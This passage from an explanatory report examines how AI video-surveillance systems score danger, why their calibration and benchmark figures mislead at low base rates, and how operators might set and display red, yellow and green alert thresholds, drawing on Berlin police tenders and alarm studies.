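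To measure calibration, testers sort clips into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of clips that are really dangerous. An invented test with 1,000 clips might give:

| Average score in the bin | Clips | Dangerous clips | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.30 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of clips:

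0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.09.

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) calculates calibration error with 15 bins of equal width. This single figure can be misleading in surveillance because almost all footage is quiet, so the quiet bins dominate the average. Here the error is 0.09, but the gap is more than three times as large among the clips most likely to turn red.

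A common repair is Platt scaling, which *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* also uses. Developers set aside labelled clips that the software has not trained on and fit two numbers, a and b, in the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b)).

With a = 4 and b = −3.2, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.50 and a raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.06, close to the actual shares in the table. As long as a is positive, the clips stay in the same order, so the adjustment doesn't change the AUC.

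Developers of recent systems often don't calibrate their scores. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Anomaly-Guided Observation and Two-Level Semantic Feedback for Training-Free Video Anomaly Analysis*, warn readers not to treat their adjusted scores as calibrated probabilities. Bekit and colleagues call their score "calibrated", but they adjust it with a floor and a ceiling chosen by hand. If both are set at 0.5, a clip that the model labels anomalous but gives an anomaly probability of 0.3 moves up to 0.5, and one that it labels normal but gives an anomaly probability of 0.6 moves down to 0.5. Neither change uses data on how often such clips turn out to be anomalous.

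### Why calibration doesn't last

Calibration holds for the footage developers fitted it on. It most often fails when the base rate changes, meaning that dangerous events become more or less common in the footage as a whole.

Suppose that 10% of the clips in the calibration set show danger and that a score of 0.8 is exactly right there. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Before anyone looked at the clip, the odds were 1 to 9, so the evidence in the picture multiplied them by 36. On a platform where one clip in 1,000 is dangerous, the same evidence gives odds of

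36 × 1/999 ≈ 0.036,

or a probability of about 3.5%. Of 100 clips scored 0.8 on that platform, only three or four would be dangerous, even if the software recognised fights as well as it had in the test. A match day would shift the figure again, because fights may become more common while the crowd hides more of each body.

Replacing a camera may raise or lower the scores even when nothing on the platform has changed. In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) compared scores for entirely normal footage from UCF-Crime. They grouped the videos by recording properties and checked how often a score from one group was higher than a score from the other. Without bias, this should happen in about half of all pairs. It happened in 56% to 71% of pairs when the groups differed in resolution, depending on the model, and in up to 83% when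 they differed in colour encoding. All the models they examined had both biases.

Seasons probably have similar effects. Winter coats hide elbows and knees, snow and early darkness change the image, and a model of normality built from July footage includes none of this. The direct solution is to collect new labelled clips from each camera and refit the formula. But if a camera records one fight a week, collecting 50 takes almost a year, and the conditions change with the seasons in the meantime.

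### What the usual benchmark leaves out

Researchers compare systems on shared test sets, usually by AUC or average precision for single frames. *Look Inside Each Video* (2026) surveyed 113 papers and found one of these two measures in 112 of them. Only eight reported average precision for whole events. Recent AUC figures look like this:

| System | Needs labelled videos of anomalies for training | AUC |
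|---|---|---|
| GS-MoE (2025) | Yes | UCF-Crime 91.58% |
| DSANet (2026) | Yes | UCF-Crime 89.40% |
| VADTree (2025) | No | UCF-Crime 84.74%, XD-Violence 90.44% |
| QVAD (2026) | No | UCF-Crime 84.28% |
| PARSEE-VAD (2026) | No | UCF-Crime 85.15%, XD-Violence 93.00%, MSAD 90.55% |
| SAAF (2026) | No | XD-Violence 92.07%, MSAD 86.70% |
| Park and colleagues (2026) | No | UCF-Crime 86.25%, XD-Violence 91.74%, MSAD 86.0% |

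Abdulaziz and Bondarev list the figures for GS-MoE and DSANet, and Wang and colleagues list those for VADTree. AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds and ignores the base rate, so a buyer cannot infer from these high scores that a system will raise few false alarms.

If 100 cameras sent video in ten-second clips, they would produce 36,000 clips an hour, nearly all harmless. Two systems could both score these clips with an AUC of 95%. System A ranks 5% of the harmless clips above every dangerous one and the rest below. System B ranks 95% of the dangerous clips above every harmless one and the rest below every harmless one. System A has to raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour to catch any dangerous clips, while system B can catch 95% of them with no false alarms.

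AUC and average precision can diverge almost as far in real results. For the "abuse" videos in UCF-Crime, Song and Lee's weighted yes-or-no score had an average AUC of 94.7% but an average precision of 0.33%. Abusive frames are so rare in that comparison that even a small share of the normal frames far outnumbers them. For assault, the AUC was 99.3% and the average precision was 82.2%.

Rashidi converted the scores into false alarms per hour. At the threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, the median was 31,931. This counts every frame separately at ten frames a second, so the maximum is about 36,000. Real software would merge neighbouring frames into one alert, so staff would receive far fewer messages, but the detector would still be signalling an alarm for most of the hour. Even on their own scenes, the detectors reached 26,406 false alarms an hour.

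A frame-by-frame score that flickers around the threshold during one fight can produce a dozen separate alerts while barely lowering the AUC. Rashvand and colleagues therefore tested three skeleton-based detectors on whole events. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped with the real event for at least 20% of the total time covered by the two. On the NWPUC dataset, the detectors had frame-level AUCs of 62% to 64%, but fewer than 10% of their detections were correct by this lenient standard. Smoothing the scores and discarding very short alerts can reduce the flicker, but this adds some delay.

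Another problem is that AUC normally compares frames from different videos, so a model can do well by giving high scores to whole videos that look like crime footage, without finding the moment of the crime. On a fixed camera, such a model might raise the alarm permanently or never. Abdulaziz and Bondarev therefore recalculated the AUC within each video. GS-MoE fell from 91.6% to 86.8%, and VadCLIP, an older system, from 87.8% to 67.6%. They also repeatedly drew random samples of the test videos to see which differences between models were reliable. Among models that used the same image features, no difference of 0.4 to 0.5 points was reliable, although recent papers claim improvements of that size.

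Tied scores are a further problem for models that state a rating. The evaluation program published with UCF-Crime processes tied frames one by one, as if they had an order. Song and Lee calculated that, for stated ratings, the most and least favourable orders differ by an average of 31 points of AUC. To interpret the AUC of such a system, a buyer needs to know how the testers handled ties.

### Where the training footage comes from

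The Mannheim developers would ideally train their software on recordings of real assaults in public squares, but Fraunhofer IOSB says practically none exist, for data protection reasons. Developers are left with footage from the web and staged scenes. Fraunhofer IOSB also says that only the project itself would show how reliably the software works.

Web videos show real violence, but people mostly upload them because something remarkable happens. Datasets built from them therefore largely lack the uneventful hours in which a real system would raise most of its false alarms. About 8% of the frames in the UCF-Crime test set are anomalous, as are 23% of those in XD-Violence, which also includes film scenes. If a platform camera records one minute of fighting a day, the share is 0.07%. Crime videos and normal videos may also come from different kinds of cameras, so the software could learn to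 recognise the type of camera rather than the crime.

The labels have faults too. Rashvand and colleagues found "events" lasting only a few frames in ShanghaiTech, a widely used campus dataset. They removed these as probable labelling errors because no human action lasts only a fraction of a second.

Developers who use staged footage, as in the project on Bremen's trams, can choose the camera, the light and the type of attack, and they know exactly when each blow falls. But actors avoid hurting each other, may exaggerate their movements and usually have more room than passengers in a packed tram. The harmless scenes need as much care as the fights. The Hamburg police software apparently mistook hugs for choking, and a training set will help with that only if it includes people hugging.

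## Where to set the boundaries between the levels

A company that uses danger-scoring software has to decide at which scores yellow and red begin. German operators describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers, such as Dortmund's "high probability". Schwarzbeck (2026) writes in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* that the software at Kottbusser Tor reports a scene if it is sufficiently likely to be relevant to the police. The right threshold depends on how rare danger is and on what staff do when an alert arrives.

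### A day with 100 cameras

Imagine a company with 100 cameras whose software cuts the video into ten-second clips. All the figures in this example are invented. Each camera produces 8,640 clips a day, so the software scores 864,000 clips, of which 20 show something dangerous. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. The day's results are:

true alerts: 20 × 0.90 = 18

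false alarms: 863,980 × 0.001 ≈ 864

precision: 18 / (18 + 864) ≈ 2%

Staff receive an alert every 98 seconds, day and night, and only one in 49 is about real danger.

The cause is the low base rate. Only one clip in 43,200 is dangerous. The system raises an alert for 90% of dangerous clips and 0.1% of safe ones, so an alert multiplies the odds of danger by 900, but this only raises them to about 1 to 48.

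Even perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because there would be 20 true alerts and still 864 false alarms, a precision of 2.3%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, raising precision to 17%. For half of all alerts to be real, the software could flag only one harmless clip in 48,000. A supplier who promises a false-positive rate "below 1%" therefore tells the buyer very little, because a rate just under 1% would mean a false alarm every ten seconds.

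A precision as low as 2% is realistic. According to the hearing transcript from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, Marx said that the Hamburg police test had produced 1,400 alerts, of which 11 were relevant to the police. That is a precision of about 0.8%, although Knopp told the same committee that the Hamburg police did not consider their own figures particularly valid.

### Splitting the alerts into red and yellow

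The company now adds a second, higher threshold. Suppose 12 of the 20 dangerous clips and 0.001% of the harmless ones score above it.

| Level | Dangerous clips a day | Harmless clips a day | Share that is dangerous | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 8.6 | 58% | Every 70 minutes |
| Yellow | 6 | 855 | 0.7% | Every 100 seconds |
| Green | 2 | 863,116 | 0.0002% | No alert |

The software still finds 18 dangerous clips and raises 864 false alarms a day, but staff now have a red level with about 21 alerts a day, more than half of them real. Almost all yellow alerts are false, but they include a third of the dangerous clips the software finds. Switching yellow off would remove 99% of the false alarms, but the company would miss eight dangerous clips a day instead of two.

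Whether the yellow level is worth keeping depends on how staff respond to each alert. If an operator glances at each one for ten seconds, checking all 861 takes 2.4 hours a day, or 24 minutes for every dangerous clip found, which may be a reasonable use of someone's time. If a guard spends ten minutes walking to each one, the company needs six guards on duty around the clock just for yellow alerts.

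The meaning of the levels also changes with the base rate, even if the thresholds and the software's performance stay the same.

| Day | Dangerous clips | Alerts | Precision of red | Precision of yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2 | 866 | 12% | 0.07% |
| Ordinary | 20 | 882 | 58% | 0.7% |
| Match day | 200 | 1,044 | 93% | 6.6% |

Danger is 100 times as common on the match day as on the quiet day, but staff receive only about a fifth more alerts, so they can hardly tell from the number of alerts which kind of day it is. A company that tested its software only on match days would think a red alert almost certainly meant danger, but on a quiet day seven out of eight red alerts would be false.

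### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a clip shows danger, C_false the cost of an action nobody needed, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real danger alone. The action is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss.

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so staff should act when

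p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

This applies the general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that classification software should choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed danger is relative to a needless action. The company doesn't have to give a broken jaw a value in money, but it does have to decide how many needless actions it would accept to avoid one missed danger. If it would accept 25 needless walks by a guard, the threshold for sending a guard is 1/26, or 3.8%. The following table uses invented numbers, with the burden of a ten-second glance as one unit.

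| Response | Cost if needless | Cost of a missed danger | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator looks at the picture | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A guard walks over | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| Armed police arrive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Sending armed police can do serious harm, because officers who expect a weapon might hurt somebody holding an umbrella. On these figures, an average yellow alert, at 0.7%, justifies a glance but not sending a guard. The glance changes the probability, though. If the operator sees a knife, p might jump to 90%, and the stronger responses become worthwhile.

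The thresholds also depend on the kind of event. If the suspected danger is a gunman, the harm from a miss might be rated 100,000 instead of 1,000, and the threshold for armed police falls from 50% to 1%. A company that uses one red boundary for every kind of event will set it too high for some and too low for others.

The rule assumes that acting averts the harm. If it averts only a share r of the harm, the threshold becomes

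C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss).

For the guard, the threshold rises from 3.8% to 5.4% if r is 0.7, and to 29% if r is 0.1. If guards always arrive after the fight is over, r is zero and sending them is never worthwhile by this measure, although they might still help the injured. An operator's glance doesn't prevent anything by itself, so at night, when no guard is on duty and the police need half an hour, the company may gain little by having an operator check hundreds of yellow alerts.

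The derivation also leaves out the downsides of an action that turns out to be justified. Including them would raise the guard's threshold only from 3.8% to 4%. They could matter more for armed police, because their arrival may also endanger bystanders during a real attack.

The hardest question is whose losses to count. The company's accounts include the guard's time but not the fear of somebody stopped for no reason. Kottbusser Tor is a zone where knives and other weapons are banned, so the police may check people there without a specific reason. Schwarzbeck points out that the officer at the screen therefore doesn't need to recognise an offence before ordering a check, and that such checks can be humiliating or even traumatic. If the police assign a needless patrol 40 units for their own time, the threshold is 3.8%. If they add 160 units for the harm to the people they stop, it rises to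 17%.

### The marginal alert

The company should set yellow's lower boundary using the marginal alert, the one that only just makes it into the level, rather than the level's average. Yellow's average of 0.7% is seven times the 0.1% needed for a glance, but that doesn't show that the company could safely lower the boundary and look at more clips.

Suppose the 400 lowest-scoring yellow alerts each day include a dangerous clip only once every five days. That is 0.2 a day, or 0.05% of these alerts, half the rate needed to justify a glance. The company should therefore raise the boundary between green and yellow so that these alerts turn green. Adding up the penalties in the table of responses, with one unit per false alarm and 1,000 per miss, confirms this.

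| An operator looks at | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 9 | 8 | 8,009 |
| Red and the upper part of yellow | 464 | 2.2 | 2,664 |
| Red and all of yellow | 864 | 2 | 2,864 |

The same mistake is more serious at the top of the scale. On average, 58% of red alerts are dangerous, which is above the 50% needed to send armed police. But if the ten highest-scoring red alerts contain 9 of the 12 dangerous clips, the other 11 or so contain only 3, or about 28%. Sending armed police to every red alert would mean sending them to these lower-scoring ones too. To avoid this, the company would need a further level above red, or an operator would have to confirm the danger first.

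A company with well-calibrated scores could use the formula's result as its threshold. Otherwise, it can try many thresholds on labelled footage and choose the one with the lowest total cost. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides, warns that the theoretical threshold is not always the best in practice, for example because the model is the wrong kind or the data are limited. In its credit-risk example, the formula gives 75%, but the threshold with the lowest measured cost is substantially different. The slides recommend measuring cost on data not used for training. If two thresholds have the same cost, they recommend the one in the wider valley of the cost curve, where a small error in setting the threshold raises the cost less.

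The boundary between green and yellow is especially hard to measure, because collecting 20 dangerous clips from the bottom of yellow would take 100 days. The company would also have to know what it missed in green, where there are two dangerous clips among 863,116 harmless ones. Nobody will watch all of those, so the company will learn about misses mainly from victims, witnesses and staff who happened to be there. For at least the first few months, the boundary will be little more than an informed guess.

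The boundary also depends on how much time the operator has. If the operator can check only 300 clips a day, checking one takes ten seconds and also leaves another unchecked. The boundary should then move up until about 300 alerts a day remain.

### The case against coloured grids

A company that grades both confidence and severity might put one on each axis of a grid and colour the cells green, yellow and red. Risk managers call this a risk matrix. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that they use such tables to rank risks and propose actions based on the ranking.

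Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Even a four-cell grid can produce both errors. In one such grid, confidence and severity each run from 0 to 1, and values of 0.5 or more count as high. Alerts high on both are red, those high on only one are yellow, and the rest are green.

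| Invented alert | Confidence | Severity | Confidence × severity | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fist fight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Red |
| Possible knife attack | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.47 | Yellow |
| Friendly shoving | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yellow |

The knife attack has almost twice the expected harm of the fist fight but gets a lower colour level. It gets the same level as the shoving, although its expected harm is more than 45 times as high.

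Cox showed that when the more serious risks are the less frequent ones, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than a random choice. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the theorem for project managers, many of whom believe that the colours reflect an underlying numerical ranking. The same problem can arise when a matrix uses confidence instead of frequency. Suppose that confidence and severity always add up to 0.75. A shove with confidence 0.65 and severity 0.10 is yellow, with an expected harm of 0.065. A stabbing with confidence 0.10 and severity 0.65 is also yellow, with the same expected harm. A beating with 0.375 for each is green, although its expected harm is 0.14. Among alerts whose confidence and severity add up to 0.75, every green one has a higher expected harm than every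 yellow one. An operator choosing between a green and a yellow alert would therefore always be wrong if they followed the colours, but would be right about half the time if they tossed a coin.

Surveillance software might behave a little like this. Its developers can find plenty of footage of shoving, but stabbings are rare, quick and often half hidden by the attacker's body. The software's confidence would then tend to be lowest for some of the worst events.

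Some critics would abandon risk matrices altogether. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessments that use probability distributions. JPT, an oil-industry journal, describes a review of 30 papers that promote matrices as best practice. The journal lists the merging of different risks into one rating among the known deficiencies of matrices.

Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but defends them as a way to set priorities with some consistency and direct decision-makers to the most important risks. In a later reply, Talbot objects that studying a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs doesn't reflect real-world results. That objection is fair for workshops, where the discussion may be worth more than the rating, but it has little bearing on a control room, where the software colours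 an alert in a fraction of a second without any discussion.

A better defence of coloured alerts is that each level can stand for a single action. If probabilities of 1% and 2% both justify a glance at the clip, the difference between them has no practical effect. The company can use the cost rule to calculate a threshold for each kind of event and action, and assign the colour last. Yellow then means "look at this", and red means "send a guard". The possible knife attack and the fist fight could both be red because both justify a guard, while the shoving could stay green. This avoids the wrong rankings Cox describes, because the company combines confidence and severity without first sorting them into coarse bands.

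A colour level works only while staff can carry out its action for every alert in the level. When several yellow alerts are waiting, their colour doesn't help the operator decide which to handle first. The software should therefore keep each alert's exact score and use it to sort the queue.

### When an alert flickers between levels

Scores fluctuate, even when the scene hardly changes. Suppose that red starts at 75 and that a fight gets these scores in eight successive seconds:

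70, 77, 73, 79, 74, 78, 66, 60

The score rises above 75 three times, so staff receive three red alerts for one fight. The three common remedies affect this sequence quite differently.

The company could require the score to persist, for example by staying above 75 for three scores in a row. That never happens here, so the software would suppress the red alert. A persistence rule suits events that last, but a single kick is over in less than a second. Polizei Berlin's *Leistungsverzeichnis* (2026) uses persistence in its 30-second rule for abandoned objects, and gives noise above 85 decibels for more than ten seconds as an example of a disturbance.

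Persistence also removes fewer false alarms than it would if errors in successive clips were independent. In that case, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce two false alarms in a row only once in a million pairs of clips, and the imaginary company would have about one such pair a day instead of 864 false alarms. But two people hugging in one clip are probably still hugging in the next, and the software may well make the same mistake again. Requiring persistence can make the system miss real danger too. If the software recognises each dangerous clip with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, a rule that requires it to flag all three clips of a half-minute fight raises an alert only 73% of the time. Requiring two out of three raises this to 97%.

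A second remedy is to use separate thresholds for rising and falling scores, which engineers call hysteresis. Many thermostats work this way, so that the heating doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. If an alert turns red at 75 and stays red until the score falls below 65, the eight scores produce one red alert, which starts at 77 and ends at 60. Staff get the alert as early as before, but it stays red for a second longer. With a wider gap between the thresholds, it could stay red well after the fight has ended, and staff might hurry to an empty platform while a new alert waits. The gap should be a little wider than the score's usual fluctuation, which the company can measure on recordings of steady scenes.

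Finally, the software can merge alerts from one event, for example those that come from the same camera within 60 seconds. It sends the first red alert immediately and adds later ones to the same entry. It could also merge alerts from several cameras that show the same fight. But if a second fight starts at the other end of the platform within the minute, its alerts may be added to the first fight's entry and go unnoticed.

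| Remedy | Delay before the first alert | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three scores in a row | 2 seconds with one score a second, 20 seconds with ten-second clips | Short or fluctuating events raise no alert |
| Red from 75, ending below 65 | None | Red outlasts the danger |
| Merging within 60 seconds | None if the first alert goes out immediately, up to 60 seconds if the software collects alerts first | A second event goes unnoticed |

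These delays add to the others in the chain. Polizei Berlin wants a real-time alert to appear on the screen within four seconds. If the four seconds start once the software has applied its rule, an alert about an abandoned bag could take up to 34 seconds to appear, which is acceptable for a bag but would be far too long for a beating.

A graded system can use different remedies at different levels. A yellow alert can go out after a single high score because a needless glance wastes little of the operator's time. The software could then wait for a second or third high score before turning the alert red and sending it to a guard. The operator would already be watching during the wait.

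In the tender, the police prohibit suppressing further alerts, even while earlier ones are still open, and require staff to acknowledge every alert. Without merging, an operator would have to acknowledge the fight that triggered three alerts three times. The software could group the three under one heading without deleting any. It also has to notify staff again if a grouped event rises from yellow to red, because they might otherwise miss the most useful alert.

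Merging alerts reduces the number of messages but doesn't necessarily improve precision. Suppose the imaginary company's alerts come in runs of six, because both fights and harmless scenes typically last a minute. The 882 alerts then come from 147 scenes, 3 of them dangerous. After merging, staff receive an alert about every ten minutes instead of every 98 seconds, but still only 2% are about real danger.

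### Berlin's 25% limit

The Berlin police set a limit on false alarms for software meant to protect public buildings. The specification became public after attackers stole files from the Berlin administration in August 2026 and released them, as Kurz (2026) reports in *Was Verhaltensscanner erkennen sollen*. The software must have an overall recognition accuracy of at least 95%, and its average false-alarm rate across all scenarios should not exceed 25%. The specification doesn't define either rate. heise online calls the 25% limit quite high, but whether it is depends on what the 25% is a percentage of.

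In the example with 100 cameras and 18 true alerts a day, the two most obvious meanings give these results:

| Meaning of the limit | False alarms allowed a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of all alerts may be false | 6 | 75% |
| A quarter of harmless clips may raise an alert | 215,995 | 0.008% |

The second meaning allows 36,000 times as many false alarms as the first, or five every two seconds. The imaginary company's software would pass under the second meaning, because its false-positive rate of 0.1% is 250 times lower than the limit. It would fail under the first, because 98% of its alerts are false. Even its red alerts would fail, because 42% of them are false.

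The police probably meant the first. Marx read the limit this way when he told the committee that three out of four alerts were supposed to be real. The 95% accuracy requirement also supports this reading if "accuracy" means the share of clips that the software classifies correctly, because software that raised an alert for a quarter of harmless clips would be right only about 75% of the time. But that definition would make the accuracy requirement almost useless, since software that never raised an alert would be right about 99.998% of the time. The two requirements make the most sense together if "accuracy" means sensitivity and the 25% is the share of alerts that are false.

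On that reading, the limit is extremely strict. With a sensitivity of 95%, the imaginary company would have 19 true alerts and be allowed about six false alarms a day, or one in roughly 136,000 harmless clips. Marx made a similar calculation for Alexanderplatz, a large square in the centre of Berlin, with well over 100,000 scenes and 100 to 1,000 real incidents a day. He concluded that the false-positive rate would have to be orders of magnitude lower than research has achieved on real data. If the software caught every incident, the rate could be at most about 0.03% with 100 incidents and 0.3% with 1,000. His incident numbers seem high, since the police recorded little more than one assault a day at Kottbusser Tor in 2025. With one incident among 100,000 scenes, the software could raise only one false alarm every three days.

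Averaging "across all scenarios" is also ambiguous. Suppose that abandoned objects and damaged fences each produce ten alerts, none of them false, while people lingering "for no reason" produce 1,000 alerts, of which 750 are false. The average of the three rates is 25%, so the software passes, even though 74% of the 1,020 alerts that staff receive are false.

The result also depends on who measures it. At Kottbusser Tor, which belongs to a separate project, the police and the contractor will assess the software together, and the Senate does not plan an external study, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften* (2026). For the public buildings, the testers may have to stage incidents, because real attacks on a city hall are rare. If they stage 300 during the three-month test and the software detects all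 of them, it can raise 100 false alarms and stay within the 25% limit. Over the following nine months of trial operation, the same software would raise about 300 false alarms. If there were three real incidents in that time, 99% of its alerts would be false. The number of false alarms per camera per day would be the same in both periods, so a limit on that number would be much harder to meet by staging more incidents.

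## How staff respond to colour-coded levels

Well-chosen boundaries only help if staff treat the levels differently. In the example with 100 cameras, a red alert is more than 80 times as likely as a yellow one to show real danger, so an operator who gives both the same attention wastes most of that attention. With a single kind of alert, the operator can't tell real dangers from false alarms without checking each one.

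In 1988, the psychologists Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which shows how likely an alarm is to be right. People would act at once on the most reliable alarms, check only the doubtful ones, and have more time for their other work. The psychologists' experiment had just four participants and found a benefit only when the workload was high.

### Experiments with two, three and four levels

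Most of the later evidence comes from one laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. In Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 study, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They did subtractions to order chemicals and, every eight seconds, decided whether to repair a container that an alarm system had assessed. Half had a system with green and red lights, and the other half had one that added amber.

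Both systems raised 68 alerts for every 100 containers, and 43% of these alerts were correct. The three-level system divided them into 16 red alerts (88% correct) and 52 amber alerts (29% correct). Half the people in each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

| What participants did | Red, two levels | Amber, three levels | Red, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
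| No picture: repaired the container | About 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Picture available: checked it first | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Picture available: repaired without checking | 1% | 1% | 63% |

When people had no picture to check, they made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two. When they had one, they looked up most of the doubtful cases, so the number of levels made no difference to accuracy. The three-level group completed more orders in both conditions, so the third level saved attention for other work.

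In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk added a fourth level and tested 44 students, who could not check a picture. The four-level system gave 16 red alerts (88% correct), 18 amber ones (50%) and 34 yellow ones (18%). On average, the students acted on all 16 red alerts, 12 amber ones and one yellow one. With three levels, they acted on all 16 red alerts and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. With two levels, they acted on 38 of the 68 red alerts.

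The students couldn't tell right alerts from wrong ones within a level, so we can use these averages to estimate their mistakes per 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty.

| System | Needless repairs | Faults left unrepaired | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 21.8 | 13.8 | 35.6 |
| Three levels | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23.1 |
| Four levels | 8.8 | 9.8 | 18.6 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer wrong decisions with each added level, but the gain came from a drop in needless repairs. The difference in unrepaired faults was not statistically significant. The number of levels also made no difference to the ordering task this time.

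The students with two levels would have done better to ignore the alarm, making only 30 wrong decisions. A needless repair and an unrepaired fault each lost two points, so by the cost rule for thresholds, acting was worthwhile only when an alert was more than 50% likely to be right. Ignoring yellow alerts that were right 18% of the time was therefore the correct strategy. In a control room, the same habit would be a serious mistake, because missing a stabbing does far more harm than a needless glance.

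Wiczorek and colleagues also noted that the students might have treated the four levels as two, grouping yellow with green and amber with red. A later experiment in the same laboratory tested this with 60 people. One group used a two-level alarm with a stricter threshold, set at the boundary between yellow and amber, so that 69% of its alarms were right. This group acted on practically all of them and left fewer faults unrepaired than any other group, although the stricter alarm overlooked more faults. A company might therefore get much of the benefit of levels from a single, more reliable kind of alert.

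Other studies give a mixed picture:

- Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared three, four and five levels with 48 people. Four and five levels led to more correct decisions than three, but five were no better than four.
- Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage over two levels when checking an alarm took more effort.
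- Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, found no benefit of three levels over two for student pilots. Their levels reflected the distance between aircraft, so they were closer to urgency than to likelihood.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment closer to camera work, in which 18 graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. Software labelled the images using either two labels ("Danger" and "Safe") or four (adding "Warning" and "Possible safe"). When the software was right about 70% or 80% of images, the number of labels made no significant difference to the students' performance. At 90%, the students did worse with four labels than with two, and worse than the software would have done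 alone. Zhou suggests that the extra labels caused confusion when the software was nearly always right. Only six students worked at each accuracy level, so one or two poor performers could have had a large effect on the results.

Zhou recommends graded alerts for less reliable systems and two levels for reliable ones. That advice is hard to apply to cameras, because a system can be reliable by one measure and unreliable by another. The imaginary company's software classifies 99.9% of clips correctly, but 98% of its alerts are false. In the experiment, high accuracy went together with reliable alerts because 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item.

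The Berlin experiments have the same limitation. Alerts at their least reliable level were correct 18% of the time, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary yellow camera alert. If operators ignored yellow alerts as thoroughly as the students did, the company would respond to about 12 of its 20 dangerous clips a day instead of 18. The software's sensitivity would still be 90%, but only about 60% of dangerous clips would get a response.

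### Green

Green means that no score crossed a threshold, but staff may read it as "safe". How far they do so probably depends on what they know about the system. In Zhou's least reliable two-label condition, the software labelled 58 of 100 images "Safe", and nine of those contained a forbidden item. The students knew how reliable it was and said in interviews that they felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully. Those with the 90% system were willing to let it hide the "safe" images, although three of those 66 contained a forbidden item.

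These error rates and reported attitudes come from a laboratory. Camera operators plausibly relax when they see green, since they have many other pictures to watch, but this is an inference.

Even where green is extremely reliable for listed behaviours, as at the imaginary company, it doesn't rule out unlisted ones, such as a man walking about with a rifle. An operator also can't assume that a quiet display means the camera is working. In Dortmund, the monitor stays black until the software finds a match, so a crashed program could look the same as an evening without incidents unless staff get a separate fault message.

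Medical devices offer a better model. The Johner Institute, which advises manufacturers on medical-device rules, classes the failure of an air-bubble detector as a technical alarm, because air could reach the patient unnoticed. A camera display could show a fault when the lens is covered or the software has stopped. When the system is working but finds nothing, the display could show grey with the words "nothing detected" instead of green.

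### Yellow

Staff may not know what to do when they see a yellow alert. *An efficient hybrid CNN–transformer framework for real-time weapon detection and face recognition*, a 2026 proposal for camera software that detects weapons, shows how the problem can start in the design. The middle of its five coloured levels covers unusual crowd behaviour and unauthorised access, and calls for more surveillance or preventive action. An operator who sees the colour still has to choose between watching a crowd and sending someone into it. The level below includes false alarms, but software that could identify an alert as false wouldn't need to send it.

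Researchers have measured slow and infrequent responses to middle-level alarms in hospitals, but not in camera control rooms. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, observed intensive care units in an Istanbul hospital. Red alarms there were critical, yellow ones were medium-priority warnings about the patient, and white ones were technical or informational. In one unit, nurses took an average of 13 seconds to respond to red, 36 to yellow and 43 to white. In the comparison units, they responded more slowly to yellow (57 seconds) than to white (46 seconds), the reverse of the intended order.

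Nurses tend to describe their behaviour as more orderly. In a 2026 survey, *Nurses’ Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors in Malawian Critical Care Units*, respondents gave an average of 4.38 out of 5 to the statement that they prioritise simultaneous alarms by level. The two studies took place in different countries, but even without that difference, self-reports are a weak guide to response times.

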